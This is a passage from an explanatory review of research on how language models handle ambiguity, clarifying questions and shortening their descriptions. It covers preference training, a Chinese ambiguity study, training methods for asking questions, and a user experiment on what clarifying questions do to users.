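Agreement tended to fall during preference training, while the first stage had no clear effect. But only follow-up questions became rarer. Acknowledgements and clarifying questions became more common but came at less human-like moments. Preference training also began from the copy with the best agreement, so some of the later fall could be due to chance.

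Llama models trained on real human feedback provide better evidence that preference training reduces grounding acts. Grounding acts fell by 7% on average with one training method and by 12% with another, and agreement with people fell by about 40% with both.

The preference data suggest a reason, since only 13.8% of the preferred replies in UltraFeedback contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that people who judge single replies tend to agree on qualities that favour an immediate answer, such as accuracy, relevance and clarity.

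Suppose that "the glasses" is equally likely to mean drinking glasses or spectacles. A right answer has a value of 1 to the user, a wrong one has a value of 0, and asking a question first subtracts 0.1. Guessing then has an average value of 0.5, while asking first and then answering correctly has a value of 0.9. But a rater who compares only the first replies sees a complete answer and a question that hasn't helped yet. If the rater assumes the same meaning that the answer is based on, the answer looks perfect. Over many such comparisons, a model can learn to answer at once even when asking would serve the user better.

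Preference training can't be the whole explanation for the failures, because Mistral asked clarifying questions in only 0.5% of its messages before that stage began. Prompting GPT-3.5 to clarify, follow up and acknowledge didn't solve the problem either. It raised the share of messages with follow-up questions from 11% to 42%, far above the human rate, and the few clarifying questions matched the timing of human ones no better than chance.

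### Ambiguous Chinese before and after instruction tuning

A base model has only learned to predict text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to follow requests. In May 2026, Mo, Lu and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of five Qwen models in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*. They built a dataset of 2,414 ambiguous and 3,298 clear Chinese phrases and sentences, and used an existing collection.

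The Chinese phrase 保护主人的猫 can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". A translator has to choose one meaning in English, so Mo and colleagues had each model translate every sentence 50 times. They grouped the translations by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups, which is 0 if all 50 mean the same thing. The table gives average entropy for the new dataset, with the ratio between ambiguous and clear sentences.

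| Model | Base: ambiguous | Base: clear | Ratio | Tuned: ambiguous | Tuned: clear | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.61 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.23 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.23 | 0.99 | 1.24 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.32 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.33 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.20 | 0.98 | 1.22 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.28 |

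Mo and colleagues conclude that base models capture more of the range of meanings and that instruction tuning makes models overconfident. The results for the cat phrase support this. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave the first meaning 36% of the time and the second 46%. After tuning, it gave the first every time, while the tuned version of Qwen3-14B, a closely related model, gave the second every time.

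The averages are harder to interpret because the base models' translations also varied much more on clear sentences. Some of that variety was bad translation, since their average quality was slightly lower. By the ratio, four of the five tuned models separated ambiguous from clear sentences better than their base versions, and all five did on the older collection. But when Mo and colleagues counted how often the ambiguous sentence in a matched pair produced more varied translations, the base models generally did better. Tuning probably suppresses alternative readings in the output more than it removes the model's sensitivity to ambiguity. In either case, a user who sees a single translation gets no sign of the other reading.

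The tuned models also did badly when asked directly whether a sentence was ambiguous. The best accuracy on the new dataset was 63%, compared with 58% for always answering "no". Reasoning step by step made their answers more balanced, but they could still reach the wrong conclusion. Given a phrase that means either "all damaged machinery" or "completely damaged machinery", Qwen3-32B wrote out both readings, dismissed one as less natural and declared the phrase unambiguous. Its lack of experience with broken machines had not stopped it from finding the second reading.

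### Training models to ask

If judging single replies discourages questions, one remedy is to judge a question by what happens after it. CollabLLM, which Khebour and Krishnaswamy cite, rewards a reply for its effects on simulated later turns of the conversation. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, use a similar idea to prepare training examples without human labels:

1. Five different models answer the same request, such as "Recommend some coffee shops". If their answers differ in meaning, the request is probably unclear.
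2. Another model checks whether the request lacks essential information, and a further one settles any disagreement with the first step.
3. For an unclear request, a model writes three possible questions and simulates a user's reply to each.
4. The five models answer again with each reply added, and the program keeps the question that brings their answers closest together.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 10,000 such examples correctly decided whether to ask a question in 82% of cases on one test, compared with 56% and 61% for two models of the same size without this training. On CLAMBER, a broader test, it reached only 65%, against 53% and 55%. Choosing questions by their simulated effects helped the model ask about the right missing detail. Before a final round of reinforcement learning, 55% of its questions on the first test did so, compared with 43% when the researchers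 didn't choose questions this way.

Another version, trained on examples from a third test, scored 90% on that test and 56% on CLAMBER. Each dataset has its own standard for when a request is clear enough, and a model can learn one standard without learning to judge when a question is worth asking.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, used a task with a definite answer. A shopper asks something like "What size is that jacket?", and the model receives a written list of the items the shopper could mean. The model can name an item or ask about a feature, such as brand, price or position. It gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong answer and loses 0.1 for each question it asks.

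Before training, and without instructions about the task, Qwen2.5-7B asked a question in 52% of the cases where only one item was possible and failed to ask one in 74% of the ambiguous cases. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart. Khebour and Krishnaswamy then trained it to imitate a program that was given the right item. After this training, it asked in every ambiguous case and in none of the others, although its input was still only text.

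This is a large improvement, but the task made the decision easy. A question was needed only when the list had more than one item, so the model could decide from the length of the list. Knowing how many questions to ask was harder. When the program needed three, even the best training method led to the right item after exactly three questions only 56% of the time, though in nearly a third of these cases three questions couldn't have identified the item. The simulated shopper also always replied accurately, which real shoppers don't always do.

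A benchmark from July 2026 suggests how much room existing models have to improve. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, gave models ambiguous questions and had GPT-5 Nano play the user. A model earned 1 point for finding the intended meaning and lost points for every word it wrote and for unhelpful questions. They compared this reward *R* with two others, one for a planning program that asks well and one for answering at once:

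$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{R_{\text{planner}} - R_{\text{model}}}{R_{\text{planner}} - R_{\text{answer at once}}}$$

A model that does as well as the planner scores 0, and one that gains nothing by asking scores 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 0.56, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.58. Llama 4 Scout found the intended meaning as often as GPT-4.1, about 80% of the time, but scored 0.97 because it took nearly twice as many turns. K2-Think V2 scored 8.75, far worse than answering at once, mostly because it wrote so much. Models did worse with vague users. Qwen 3.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.75 with cooperative users and 0.96 with vague ones.

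A score of 0 doesn't represent human performance, because the planner works from the benchmark's own list of possible meanings, which neither the models nor a person in their place would see. Neither Ta and colleagues nor the two training studies tested people on the same task, so the gains show that training helps, but not how close it brings models to human performance.

### Training models to shorten their descriptions

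Human partners in the matching games shortened their descriptions once they had agreed on a name, but models mostly didn't. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) tried to teach models to do this using text alone. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mentioned more than once. Where a character later used a shorter phrase for the same thing, they marked the short phrase as the preferred reply and the original long one as the rejected reply. In other training pairs, they reversed this preference for first mentions, when a listener couldn't yet know what the short phrase meant.

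In a matching game without pictures, each model had to describe one of four everyday words, such as "dustpan", without using any part of it, and GPT-4o mini had to pick the right one. Each word came up six times. Between the first time and the last, the trained Gemma 2 9B shortened its descriptions by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and the trained Llama 3.1 8B by 14%, from 48 to 42. Before training, neither model shortened its descriptions over the game, and neither did GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

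People got down to 17 characters, so a clear gap remained. That figure excludes the 36% of participants who kept changing their descriptions, some of whom apparently thought the instructions required it. It therefore describes people who cooperate well, and the average participant would have done worse.

In a second test, the models completed an adviser's answers in real conversations about subjects such as social security. When referring to something already mentioned, the trained Gemma used a more concise phrase than the human adviser in 109 cases and a less concise one in 97, and most of the rest were ties. It was about as brief as people on this task, but GPT-4o judged only the length of the phrases, not whether a listener would have understood them.

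Television scripts still contain examples of people being brief. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) avoided using such examples by having models play simulated games with each other. A speaker model wrote four descriptions of a picture, a listener model guessed from each, and training favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess. In later games about photographs with human listeners, the speaker's messages became 41% shorter while success rose by about 15%. By the fourth repetition of a picture, listeners responded 52% faster to this speaker than to a model that didn't adapt.

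All versions of the model could see the pictures, so the reward must explain why only one learned to be both brief and clear. Training another version on the same kind of games but rewarding only success made its messages 7% longer. Rewarding only brevity made messages so uninformative that a model listener did little better than guessing.

Perception did limit the models in the tangram games. The untrained speaker couldn't describe different figures distinctly, so training in how to communicate wouldn't have been enough. Vaduguru and colleagues first had to train the part of the model that processes images, using descriptions written by people. Messages then became 29% shorter over a game, and success rose by 27%.

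### How clarifying questions affect users

One objection to training models to ask more questions is that the questions are a burden. Some products already ask before they answer, and *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic that covers such questions. The paper's experiment suggests that the burden is small but that questions have a less obvious drawback.

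In one experiment, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the others got an answer straight away. Everybody received one correct answer and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, a user who needed a lock within one week might say that they preferred to install it themselves. The faulty answer respected this preference but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

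| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt that the assistant understood them, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Few participants thought answering the questions took much extra effort, but those who answered them spent less time checking and accepted more faulty answers. They accepted 60% of answers with a mistake on a subject the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was about something else. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people consider a point settled once they have discussed it and seen their preference respected.

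The questions seem to have made participants more willing to accept both correct and faulty answers, but no worse at telling them apart. Participants accepted correct answers more often than faulty ones by 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. The experiment also kept the number of faulty answers the same in both groups, whereas in real use questions should prevent some mistakes. If the acceptance rates carried over to real use, questions would have to reduce faulty answers by more than a quarter (1 − 39/52) for users to accept fewer of them overall.

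This is a reason to check answers more carefully after asking, and perhaps to ask about firm requirements as well as preferences. It is a weak reason to guess instead of asking, because a wrong guess about what somebody wants can also do harm. People who were asked no questions requested changes based on their own preferences in 19% of cases, compared with 11% for those who were asked.

### What training can't supply

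Training can't give a model information that never reaches it. If *x* is everything the model receives and *m* is a possible meaning, then even a perfect guesser who can't ask is right no more often than

$$\max_{m} P(m \mid x)$$

This limit is the probability of the most likely meaning. Khebour and Krishnaswamy give the simplest case, in which a guess among *n* equally likely candidates is right 1/*n* of the time. With the invented figures for the dinner table, the limit is 50% for someone who reads only the host's request and 80% for someone who also reads that people had just sat down to eat. Better training can bring a model up to the limit by teaching it which meaning is most likely, but only more input can raise the limit. A person who reads the same words has the same limit, so a wrong guess in this position isn't evidence that the person or the model lacks linguistic competence.

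Training can teach a model to get more input by asking clarifying questions. This doesn't help if nobody is there to reply, as with the agents that worked on computer tasks from incomplete instructions. The user must also be able to put the answer into words. Maria can easily type that she means the tall basket, but would find it much harder to describe how firmly to hold an egg.

An agent also needs something in its input to suggest that it should ask a question, and instructions that leave out a rule about confidential data may not do that. Training could teach an agent to check before it shares any file, but not which files this user wanted to keep private.
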